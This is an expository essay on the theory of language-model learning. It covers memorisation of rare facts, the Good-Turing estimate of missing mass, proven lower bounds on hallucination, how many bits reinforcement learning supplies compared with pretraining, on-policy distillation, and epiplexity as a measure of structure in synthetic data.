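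Feldman's evidence from real data comes from differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the trained model and so stops it memorising individual labels. In one comparison he cites, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographed house numbers. These drops fit the theory, although private training also adds noise, which may lower accuracy for other reasons.

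Besides labels, which are short, a learner may have to store details that are irrelevant to the task. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) studied examples made of d binary features. Examples in the same cluster share the same values for some features, and the rest are set by coin flips. The learner must identify which cluster a new example belongs to.

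Suppose that d is 1,000, that each cluster fixes 200 features, and that the learner has seen one member of a cluster. Another member will match it on about 600 features (the 200 fixed ones and half of the others), while an outsider will match it on about 500. Chance typically shifts these counts by only about 15, so the comparison is reliable. If the learner had kept just 50 features to save space, a member would match on about 30 and an outsider on about 25, with a typical deviation of 3.5, and among many clusters the learner would often choose the wrong one. Keeping only fixed features would make the comparison more reliable, but a single example doesn't show which those are.

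Brown and colleagues proved that for tasks of this kind, the weights of any nearly optimal learner carry a constant fraction of all the n × d bits in the sample. This holds even for an observer who already knows exactly how the data are generated, so these bits describe the particular sample and don't help predict anything else. The learner must store them because it has too few examples per cluster. With many examples per cluster, it can identify which features never change and discard the others, so a much smaller model is enough.

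The proofs assume that knowing one cluster reveals nothing about another, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language or images. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also finds memorisation necessary for high-dimensional binary data when only one relevant example is available. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, considers it unclear whether such results carry over to more typical data sets. The results do refute the claim that memorisation is always a defect of training. Nobody has established how much of what a real language model memorises is necessary in this sense.

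### Estimating what the sample missed

Cases that never appeared in the sample are harder for a learner than rare ones, because it has no examples of them to memorise. Their total probability is called the missing mass. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the sample itself, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The missing mass is about equal to the share of examples that appear exactly once.

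To see why, set one of the n examples aside. It is new relative to the remaining n − 1 exactly when it is the only one of its kind. Repeating this for every example shows that the share of one-off examples measures how often an example is new to a sample of n − 1. In symbols, if case i has probability pᵢ and N₁ cases appear once, then

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{N_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{missing mass}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}.$$

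The two sums are nearly equal for large n. With high probability, the estimate is off by at most about 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, for any distribution. The estimate also explains the 15% in Feldman's example. If 17% of the training examples are the only ones of their kind, about 17% of new examples belong to kinds the learner has never seen. A learner that guesses among ten classes gets nine tenths of those wrong, which is about 15% of all new examples.

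The estimate of missing mass is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of examples, not by the number of distinct facts. For example, a dataset might contain a million posts, each reporting what somebody had for lunch on some day. Of these, 200,000 describe a meal that no other post mentions, and the other 800,000 describe 100,000 meals an average of eight times each. Two thirds of the distinct meals appear only once, but the estimated missing mass is 200,000 out of a million, or 20%. The next post from the same source therefore has about a one in five chance of describing a meal that is not in the data.

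### A lower limit on hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses the missing mass to prove that some models must hallucinate. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, the statements it produces with a probability of one in a million have an average frequency of one in a million in the source. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration, because a model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low can reduce its loss by rescaling them.

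The argument concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from the other facts in the data. A calibrated model must give unseen statements about as much total probability as unseen facts have in the source. It can't tell which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false than true, so nearly all of this probability lands on falsehoods. With probability at least 1 − δ,

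$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \frac{N_1}{n} \;-\; \text{Mis} \;-\; \frac{3}{\delta}\cdot\frac{F}{H} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Mis is the miscalibration, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and at most 1. F and H are the numbers of true and false statements of the kind in question. This simple form of the bound also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

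For the lunch posts, N₁/n is 0.2. If a million false reports are conceivable for every true one and δ is 0.01, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.0062, so at least 19.3% of the lunches a calibrated model reports are false. The 200,000 meals mentioned once serve only to estimate how much the data left out. The model could have stored those meals, so they aren't the source of the errors.

The bound allows for a model that never invents a lunch because it copies its training posts word for word. Such a model gives the recorded lunches a total probability of 1, although they account for only 0.8 of future posts. Its miscalibration is therefore at least 0.2, which cancels the bound's first term.

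The theorem covers less than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't explain errors about systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, whose rule a model can learn, or about facts that usually appear more than once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala point out that most published articles appear in several places, so language models' notorious invented references need another explanation, perhaps limited capacity.

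### Experiments and a refinement

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the share of facts that appear only once in the training data and measured the hallucination rate. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 statements that listed a film with its actors, director, genre and year. As the share of facts appearing once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so a rate of only 50% is compatible with the bound. They used the bound as a guide and did not check it strictly. A bigram model can also combine details from two films that share a director, so missing mass may not be the only source of its errors.

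They then tested whether deliberate miscalibration reduces hallucination by fine-tuning models (training them further after their initial training) on invented biographies. For T5-Small, an older Google model, 27.65% of the facts appeared once. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions held steady, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. The theory predicts that miscalibration can help, but it doesn't explain this reversal. The models are also small by current standards.

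Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. Suppose at most K statements are true, U statements are unseen, and the training data provide no evidence about which unseen statements are true. Each unseen statement is then true with probability at most K/U. With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, that probability is at most one in a million. If 10% of a model's output consists of unseen statements, then with 99% probability at least 9.99% of its output is false. This result holds whether or not the model is calibrated, and a larger corpus doesn't help if the model's innovation rate stays the same.

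The weaker assumptions give a much weaker link to the missing mass. Das and Srivastava have to divide it by K + 1, so with a million facts, a missing mass of 20% guarantees almost nothing. Their result also depends heavily on the data containing no pattern, because only then does innovation lead to error. A model that has learned to add, for example, can correctly state a sum it never saw. In their main experiment, small models generated customer reviews, and judges decided whether each output could be a review. The share of failures closely followed the share of new outputs, but the judges were assessing plausibility rather than truth.

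### A model can decline to answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucination is avoidable. A program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. Their theorem implies that such a program must be miscalibrated, but a finished assistant need not keep the calibration it got from pretraining.

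They also extended the lower bound to models that answer questions and may abstain. The new bound fixes a weakness of the 2024 version, which failed for facts with few alternatives. A birthday without the year has 364 wrong answers for each right one, and at δ = 0.01 the third term of the earlier bound is then 0.82, large enough to cancel the guarantee. The corresponding term in the new theorem is 2/364. If a fifth of 100 million birthday statements concern people mentioned once, a calibrated model gives a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time, provided that people are asked about in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. With only a million statements, the guaranteed error rate drops to about 8% because the allowance for chance is larger. The bound is nearly tight, since Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the share of one-off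 facts.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess when they could abstain because of how tests are graded. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the question asked for an answer only if the model knew it. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random then has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. At t = 0.9, each mistake loses 9 points, and a random birthday scores about −9 on average.

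Models don't have to state falsehoods, because they can abstain. But a model that abstains has no more information about a person's birthday than one that guesses.

### Accuracy on common and rare facts

The theorems distinguish facts that appear in the training data from facts that don't. In practice, models seldom recall a fact that appears only once, and their accuracy rises gradually with the number of appearances. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), using models with public training data. For the question of where Dante was born, for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on trivia questions rose from 25% at about ten such documents to over 55% at about 10,000, or roughly ten percentage points for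 every tenfold increase.

The document counts are rough. In a hand check of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information for an answer, and another 27% contained something relevant. Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. In a more direct test, Kandpal and colleagues removed the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the training text, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many documents before the removal. This is good evidence that the documents themselves cause the difference in accuracy.

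Kandpal and colleagues argue that more text of the same kind would help little, because different web collections cover the same facts. The document counts for trivia questions in five collections had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Larger models did better on rare facts, but by extending the trend for BLOOM, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on those facts. This is a poor forecast, because such a model would be more than a million times larger than the largest they tested, and the people in the comparison could read the answer in a text.

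*Head-to-Tail* (2023) found the same decline from popular to obscure subjects in GPT-4, which correctly answered only 48% of the general-knowledge questions even about popular subjects. These results are from old models, and Li's 2026 probes of obscure facts don't count documents. Miao and Kearns changed frequency directly in their fine-tuning runs. With the amount of training data fixed, models learned faster and answered more accurately when fewer biographies appeared only once.

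Giving a model the missing text along with the question is far more effective. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose most on rare facts, overtaking accuracy on common ones.

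## How much information does each kind of training supply?

Developers train current language models in at least two ways, pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining scores the model on every token of existing text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model writes its own attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and the training algorithm makes the better attempts more likely. If the score is only pass or fail, an attempt of 10,000 tokens supplies at most one bit, while 10,000 tokens of pretraining text can supply thousands. Reinforcement learning has still produced large improvements in mathematics and programming, so a model can learn a lot from training that supplies few bits per attempt.

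### Reading absorbed bits from a loss curve

If q(x | c) is the true probability of token x after context c, and p(x | c) is the probability the model gives it, the average loss per token, in bits, splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p(x\mid c)}\right] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2\frac{1}{q(x\mid c)}\right] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2\frac{q(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c)}\right].$$

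The term that contains only q is irreducible noise, the loss that remains even for a predictor that uses the true probabilities. The last term is the learnable part, which falls to zero as the model's probabilities approach the true ones.

If a stream of biographies mentions each invented person only once and gives the month of birth as a single token, an untrained model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens needs 16 bits to encode the month. Once the model has learned that one of twelve equally likely months comes next, it needs 3.6 bits, and it can't do better on a new person. So 12.4 of the 16 bits were learnable, and the other 3.6 are noise.

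Toby Ord roughly estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a token of ordinary text carries about 16 bits for an untrained model, about 11 once the model has learned how common each token is, and about 3 for most of pretraining. These figures are upper limits on what the model can learn from a token, because the last 3 bits include noise.

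To estimate how much a model has absorbed, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the area between the loss curve and the final loss:

$$\text{bits absorbed} \;\approx\; \sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(L_t - L_{\text{final}}\right),$$

where Lₜ is the loss on token t when the model first meets it. The reasoning is that a sender and a receiver can start with identical untrained models, encode the text token by token, and train both models in the same way as they go. The total cost is the area under the loss curve, and at the end the receiver has both the text and a trained model. Sending only the text, with the finished model already in place, would cost the final loss times the number of tokens. The formula attributes the difference to the model.

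Suppose a model trains once on each of 10 billion tokens. Its loss averages 5 bits per token over the first billion tokens, 3.5 over the next four billion and 3.1 over the last five billion, and it ends at 3. A sender and receiver who train the model as they go need 34.5 billion bits to transmit the text, compared with 30 billion if they already have the finished model. By this estimate, the model absorbed 4.5 billion bits, or 0.45 per token, and nearly half of them came from the first billion tokens.

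This works only if the text is new to the model, because memorising repeated text also lowers the loss. The final loss also stays above the noise floor if the model is too small, or trained too briefly, to learn every pattern. Finzi and colleagues therefore define structure relative to a computation limit. Among all programs within the limit, they look for the one that minimises its own length plus the length of the data when encoded with it. The program's length is the data's epiplexity, and the length of the encoded data counts as random information for an observer with that much computation. Epiplexity takes a lot of computation to estimate, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) looks for a substitute that needs less and could guide training directly.

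### At most one bit per attempt

If a model passes a task with probability p, the result of one attempt carries on average

$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

bits. This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.011 bits at 0.1%. In a thousand attempts at the harder task, the one expected success supplies 10 bits and the 999 failures supply about 1.4 bits between them.

Showing the model the right answer supplies −log₂(p) bits of information, where p is the probability the model gave that answer. The table compares the two signals for a one-token answer.

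| Pass rate | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.00018 | 16.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.014 |

A learner that sees the answer can always check whether its own attempt matched, so by the data processing inequality it learns at least as much on average as it would from a pass or fail. The last row appears to favor reinforcement learning only because the right-hand column is limited to cases in which the model gave the right answer a high probability, while the middle column averages over successes and failures.

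Low pass rates also cause a practical problem. Many training algorithms compare each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. With 32 attempts and a pass rate of 0.1%, there is a 97% chance that all of them fail, which leaves the algorithm with nothing to reinforce. This is why developers order tasks by difficulty. It also helps explain the success of self-play in board games, where an opponent of equal strength keeps the pass rate near 50%.

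John Schulman showed in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that the usual algorithms can't get around this limit by using the many tokens of an attempt. In a policy gradient method, the change to the weights is a product of two things. One is the direction that would make the attempt more likely, and the other is the advantage, a single number for how much better the attempt scored than expected. The algorithm computes the direction from the model and the attempt alone, so only the advantage depends on what the task rewards. If G is the update, R the unknown reward rule and A the advantage, then

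$$I(G;R \mid \text{history}) \;\le\; H(A).$$

A larger model therefore gets no more information from an attempt than a small one. This limit applies to policy gradients and might not hold for other kinds of reinforcement learning. For example, a model also trained to predict what it will observe could learn much more from each attempt. Feedback in words can also carry more information. In an example from *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025), a learner guesses coin flips, and hearing that the coin seems to favor tails rules out more hypotheses than hearing "miss".

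### How small can the update be?

In one experiment, Schulman trained a model on about 10,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, with 32 attempts at each. He counts at most one bit per attempt, so the run supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million attempts, which by the same count supplied at most two thirds of a megabyte.

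If so little information arrives, a small adapter should have room for all of it. The smallest standard adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits in the MATH run. That would be enough even if it stored much less than the 2 bits per parameter that networks can reach after very long training. Schulman compared adapters of different sizes with training all the weights. In reinforcement learning on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, even the smallest adapter did as well as full training. On a larger and harder set of problems, adapters of different sizes learned at almost the same pace as the full model. But in supervised fine-tuning, which scores every token of example answers, the smaller adapters fell behind as training went on, apparently because they had run out of capacity.

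Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further by training combinations of fixed random matrices instead of ordinary adapter weights. Reinforcement learning on 13 trainable numbers (26 bytes) raised the GSM8K accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same numbers reached only 83%. The reinforcement learning run made three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, so the rewards supplied at most 90,000 bits, of which the update could hold 208.

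The gain of 15 points probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned. In a related experiment, the same paper reports that the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K under a different evaluation set-up, so some of the gain from 76% may come from things like answer format. Improvements on harder tests are more convincing. Training 196 parameters raised the average across six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 53.2%, compared with 55.2% for full training. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems.

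Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. They think supervised training did worse because example answers mix useful structure with irrelevant wording, and a tiny update has no room for both. Both explanations are hypotheses, but the experiments do show that a useful change can take very few bits to specify when the model already has billions of pretrained weights.

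### Bits per unit of computation

A developer with a fixed budget cares how much information each unit of computation buys. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}.$$

Reinforcement learning provides fewer samples than pretraining for the same amount of computation. A sample in pretraining is one token, while a sample in reinforcement learning is a whole attempt, which the model has to write before anyone can score it. Each attempt also supplies few bits for most of the improvement from a very low pass rate to a high one. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, as power laws for training suggest, getting from 0.001% to 0.01% takes as much as getting from 1% to 10%. Between 0.001% and 0.01%, an attempt supplies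 at most 0.0015 bits.

Ord estimated that training 2025 models on hard mathematics problems yielded less than 0.0001 bits per token, because each attempt ran to more than 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guessed that an attempt needs about a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concluded that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

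Ord checked his estimate of 3 bits per token for pretraining against the size of GPT-4, assuming 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens. The weights could then hold about 3 bits per token, but only if nearly every binary digit of every weight stores information. At the measured capacity of about 2 bits per parameter, they could hold only 0.2 bits per token. Pretraining would still supply 2,000 times as much per token as a 10,000-token attempt and 200,000 times as much as a million-token attempt, so his conclusion largely holds.

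Ord also cautions that his figures are ceilings, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the number of bits per attempt. Bits also differ in value, since the result of an attempt always bears on the task, while the exact wording of a hasty website comment has little value. He guesses that reinforcement learning produces deep ability in the tasks developers choose, and that models will pick up fewer abilities nobody planned for. He cites DeepMind's game-playing systems as a precedent. They far surpassed people at the game they trained on, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder for a system to learn another.

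### Why a few bits can be enough

A model that starts reinforcement learning already gives some probability to good solutions, so training can select among existing behaviors, which takes few bits. Picking one strategy out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, however complicated the strategies are.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, makes this exact. Take a base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning, and throw away all its failed attempts at a problem. If its pass rate is A, each successful attempt y becomes more likely by the same factor, from a(y) to a(y)/A. Dymetman proves that of all models that never fail, this filtered model is the closest to the base model. The distance between them, measured as the average log-ratio of their probabilities, is

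$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \frac{a(y)}{A}\,\log_2\frac{a(y)/A}{a(y)} \;=\; \log_2\frac{1}{A}.$$

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts therefore needs only 10 more bits to solve it every time. A single habit, such as checking a result before stating it, can raise the pass rate on many problems at once, so 320,000 bits can improve results on more than the 32,000 problems they would cover if each problem needed its own 10 bits.

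The same view explains why pretraining can be slow to improve a particular skill even though it supplies many more bits. Most of those bits concern the wording of unrelated text, and the few that bear on the skill are hard to pick out. The view also explains why reinforcement learning needs a capable model to start from. A model that never passes gets zero bits, and learning a language from nothing takes far more bits than pass-or-fail rewards could reasonably supply.

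Selection can reduce the variety of a model's solutions. A pass-or-fail reward gives the same score to a model that always writes one correct solution and one that writes a hundred different correct solutions. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. In theory, this favors the filtered model, which is the base model with its incorrect solutions removed, and so preserves the variety. Dymetman argues that a real network usually can't represent the filtered model exactly, and that strong pressure to be correct then pushes it toward a few safe solutions.

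### A score for every token

Developers can get more bits from each attempt if a stronger model grades it. In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes an attempt, and a teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The score for token x after context c is

$$\log_2 p_{\text{teacher}}(x\mid c) - \log_2 p_{\text{student}}(x\mid c).$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 64% and the teacher would have given it 1%, the token's penalty is 6 bits. An attempt of N tokens then supplies on the order of N bits, instead of one. *On-Policy Distillation* (Kevin Lu, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives an example in which a student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The largest penalties fell on the tokens where the student's reasoning first went wrong. The wrong final answer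 got no penalty, because it was predictable from the tokens before it.

Lu tested the value of the denser signal by training a Qwen model with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, then using it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, in under 10 training steps, while reinforcement learning had needed 70. With shorter attempts and smaller batches as well, training the copy used about 50 to 100 times less computation. In another run, training on 5,120 graded attempts at a single problem brought the student roughly to the teacher's level.

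The saving doesn't include the computation used to produce the teacher. Reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a strategy that works, and distillation copies the strategy after the search is over. Even so, many developers now use the method, and Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported it. The Qwen team found that it raised an AIME score from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 processor-hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Lu's replication as independent confirmation that the method is efficient. However, supplying more bits isn't always better. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues consider it unclear when the teacher's token scores help a student and when they do harm.

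In another experiment, Lu trained an assistant on a mix of ordinary chat and a company's internal documents, which no pretrained model had been trained on. The assistant's accuracy on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Lu then used the earlier version of the assistant as the teacher for on-policy distillation, which brought the instruction score back up to 83%. Accuracy on company questions also rose, to 41%, although the teacher had never been trained on the documents. The company's facts can only have come from the document training, so distillation must have made the assistant better at using what it had stored.

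### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or select them?

Researchers usually approach this question by giving the base model many attempts and measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. In 2025 Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than their base models on a single attempt but lower once k reached the hundreds. The base models could also solve almost every problem that the trained models could.

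Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the base models they were trained from, all of which already wrote out long reasoning. Yang divided each change in accuracy into three parts: finishing before the token limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and solving problems that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts. Most of the change came from finishing in time when the token limit was tight, and from getting more finished answers right when the base model had enough tokens to finish. Newly solved problems, minus those the trained model no longer solved, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang then resampled or read the 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and 3.5% of them held up as real differences.

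The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its largest model has 32 billion parameters, but it contains some evidence against Ord's guess about breadth. All 20 models had trained on competition mathematics, and the reported data mixes contained very little physics. Yet in all 16 cases where the base model usually finished within its limit, the trained model's finished answers to physics problems were right more often, which added about 3 points to accuracy on average. Greater care in reasoning apparently carried over from mathematics to physics.

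Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, token by token. The training had raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain on its own.

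These results suggest that the base model could already carry out most steps of a solution. But reinforcement learning seems to have done more than make the model more confident in its own top choices. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's top choice at the same positions, accuracy reached only 14.7%, and a sampling method that favors the base model's most probable solutions brought no consistent gain on AIME. The 4% also comes to about 250 tokens in a typical solution, which is not a trivial amount. The mixed system kept more variety than the trained model. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of them, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

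Other researchers believe that reinforcement learning can create abilities. Yang cites a report that prolonged training expanded the set of problems a model could solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple sub-tasks a model can already solve lets it build chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. For example, if a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, so rewarding only complete solutions would teach it almost nothing. Practicing each step separately supplies up to one bit per attempt, because the model passes half the time. Once each step is 99% reliable, the model solves the whole problem 82% of the time.

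By Dymetman's distance, the untrained model in this example was only 20 bits away from solving the problem every time. If we allow it a million attempts, we could say that training selected an ability it already had. But with only a thousand attempts, it would almost certainly never succeed before training, so we could fairly call the ability new.

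## Can a model learn something new from data it generates itself?

Suppose a language model's training text gave each person's month and year of birth but not the day, and that every birthday falls on one of the first 28 days of a month, as in the register of invented people. The model writes a new biography of each person and picks the day at random. A successor trains on these biographies until it states every day with confidence. It will be right one time in 28, just like its predecessor.

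The data processing inequality explains why. If the successor learns only from its predecessor's output, then

$$W \to \Theta_t \to D_t \to \Theta_{t+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad I(W;\Theta_{t+1}) \le I(W;\Theta_t),$$

where W is the world, Θₜ the weights of model number t, and Dₜ the text that model writes. Random sampling doesn't help, because a random choice made independently of the world carries no information about it. The argument seems to prove that synthetic data, meaning training data that a program generates, can never teach a model anything.

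Yet some systems have learned a great deal from data they generated themselves. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2018, started with the rules of a board game and no human games, played against itself, and reached superhuman strength. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is short too, but the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) gives further examples, including AlphaGeometry-style systems that learn from machine-generated problems and solve geometry at the level of an olympiad gold medallist.

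The inequality still holds for all these systems, so either what they learned isn't information in Shannon's sense, or some of it came from outside the model.

### Information for an observer with limited time

Shannon's measures assume an observer with unlimited computing time. For such an observer, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, because a short program called minimax can find it by working through every possible continuation. The best move therefore has zero entropy given the rules, and by this measure AlphaZero had nothing to learn. But the running time of minimax grows exponentially with the size of the board, so no real machine can finish the calculation.

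Epiplexity, by contrast, depends on how long the observer can compute. The definition in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* admits only programs P that can, within T steps, compute the probability of any possible data set and also draw samples with those probabilities. For data X, it reads

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}, \qquad S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right].$$

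Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, S_T is the epiplexity, and H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that this observer still can't predict. A string of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a string like 010101 has very little of either.

A pseudorandom generator shows how computation can increase these quantities. It is a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string, which no efficient program can tell apart from coin flips. Suppose it stretches a seed of 256 bits into a million bits. The output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits, since there are only 2²⁵⁶ seeds, and its Kolmogorov complexity is small too. For an efficient observer that doesn't have the seed, Finzi and colleagues prove that an output of n bits satisfies

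$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon \;<\; H_{\text{poly}} \;\le\; n + c, \qquad S_{\text{poly}} \;\le\; c + n\varepsilon,$$

where c is a constant and ε is the largest advantage any efficient program has at distinguishing the output from coin flips. If ε is negligible, the generator has turned 256 bits into almost a million. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

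The increase depends on the generator being hard to invert. If a short, fast program could recover the input from the output, the observer could use it, and the total description length would grow by little more than the length of that program. Finzi and colleagues therefore advise developers who want informative synthetic data to avoid transformations that are easy to invert. This isn't enough, because a pseudorandom generator is hard to invert but adds only noise, from which a model learns nothing.

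### When simple rules produce structure

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to find computations that produce something learnable. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that all change at once. A cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. The researchers ran three of these rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained transformers of many sizes to predict the final row from the starting row.

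| Rule | What each cell does at every step | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value | low | low |
| 30 | takes its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour was on | as high as possible | almost none |
| 54 | flips if at least one neighbour was on | medium | high |

Under rule 15, the 48 flips cancel out and the whole row moves 48 places, wrapping around at the end. The networks learned this quickly and then had nothing left to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as training continued, because that rule produces patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and a network can learn these patterns one after another. The differences in what the networks could learn came from the computation, since eight bits are enough to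 specify any of the rules and the final row always has zero Shannon entropy given the starting row.

This structure matters only to an observer that lacks the compute to run the rule. Finzi and colleagues also ran rule 54 for 64 steps and trained some networks to predict the final row directly and others to write out every fourth row first. With little compute, direct prediction worked better, and epiplexity rose with the budget as the networks learned more patterns. Above a certain budget, the networks that wrote out the intermediate rows suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the rule itself and could apply it repeatedly. Similarly, the rules and minimax would be enough for a player with unlimited time, but AlphaZero's time is limited, so it needs a large network to store many judgments about positions.

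A network may have to learn a procedure that the program generating its data never used. Finzi and colleagues applied four steps of rule 30 to rows of 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. The generating program only ran the rule forwards, but to predict the result well, the network had to work out which values of the hidden cells fitted the part of the outcome it had already seen. It reached the lowest possible loss, one bit per hidden cell, but the computation this took grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. The researchers compare this to a murder mystery, whose author can choose the culprit and then plant the clues, while a reader has to reason from the clues to the culprit.

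Rearranging existing data can also change how much a model learns from it. In an experiment with online chess games, Finzi and colleagues computed the final board from each game's moves and placed it before or after them. Predicting the board from the moves only requires following the game, but predicting moves that lead to a known board is harder. The board-first order gave higher epiplexity at larger computing budgets. After further training on 50,000 examples, a board-first model with 10 million parameters matched its moves-first counterpart on chess puzzles and was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

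For ordinary text, epiplexity can be estimated from scaling laws, formulas fitted to the way loss falls as models and data sets grow. If the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens D falls as (D₀/D)^β, then for networks of unlimited size

$$S_\infty = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, D_0^{\,\beta}\, D^{\,1-\beta}.$$

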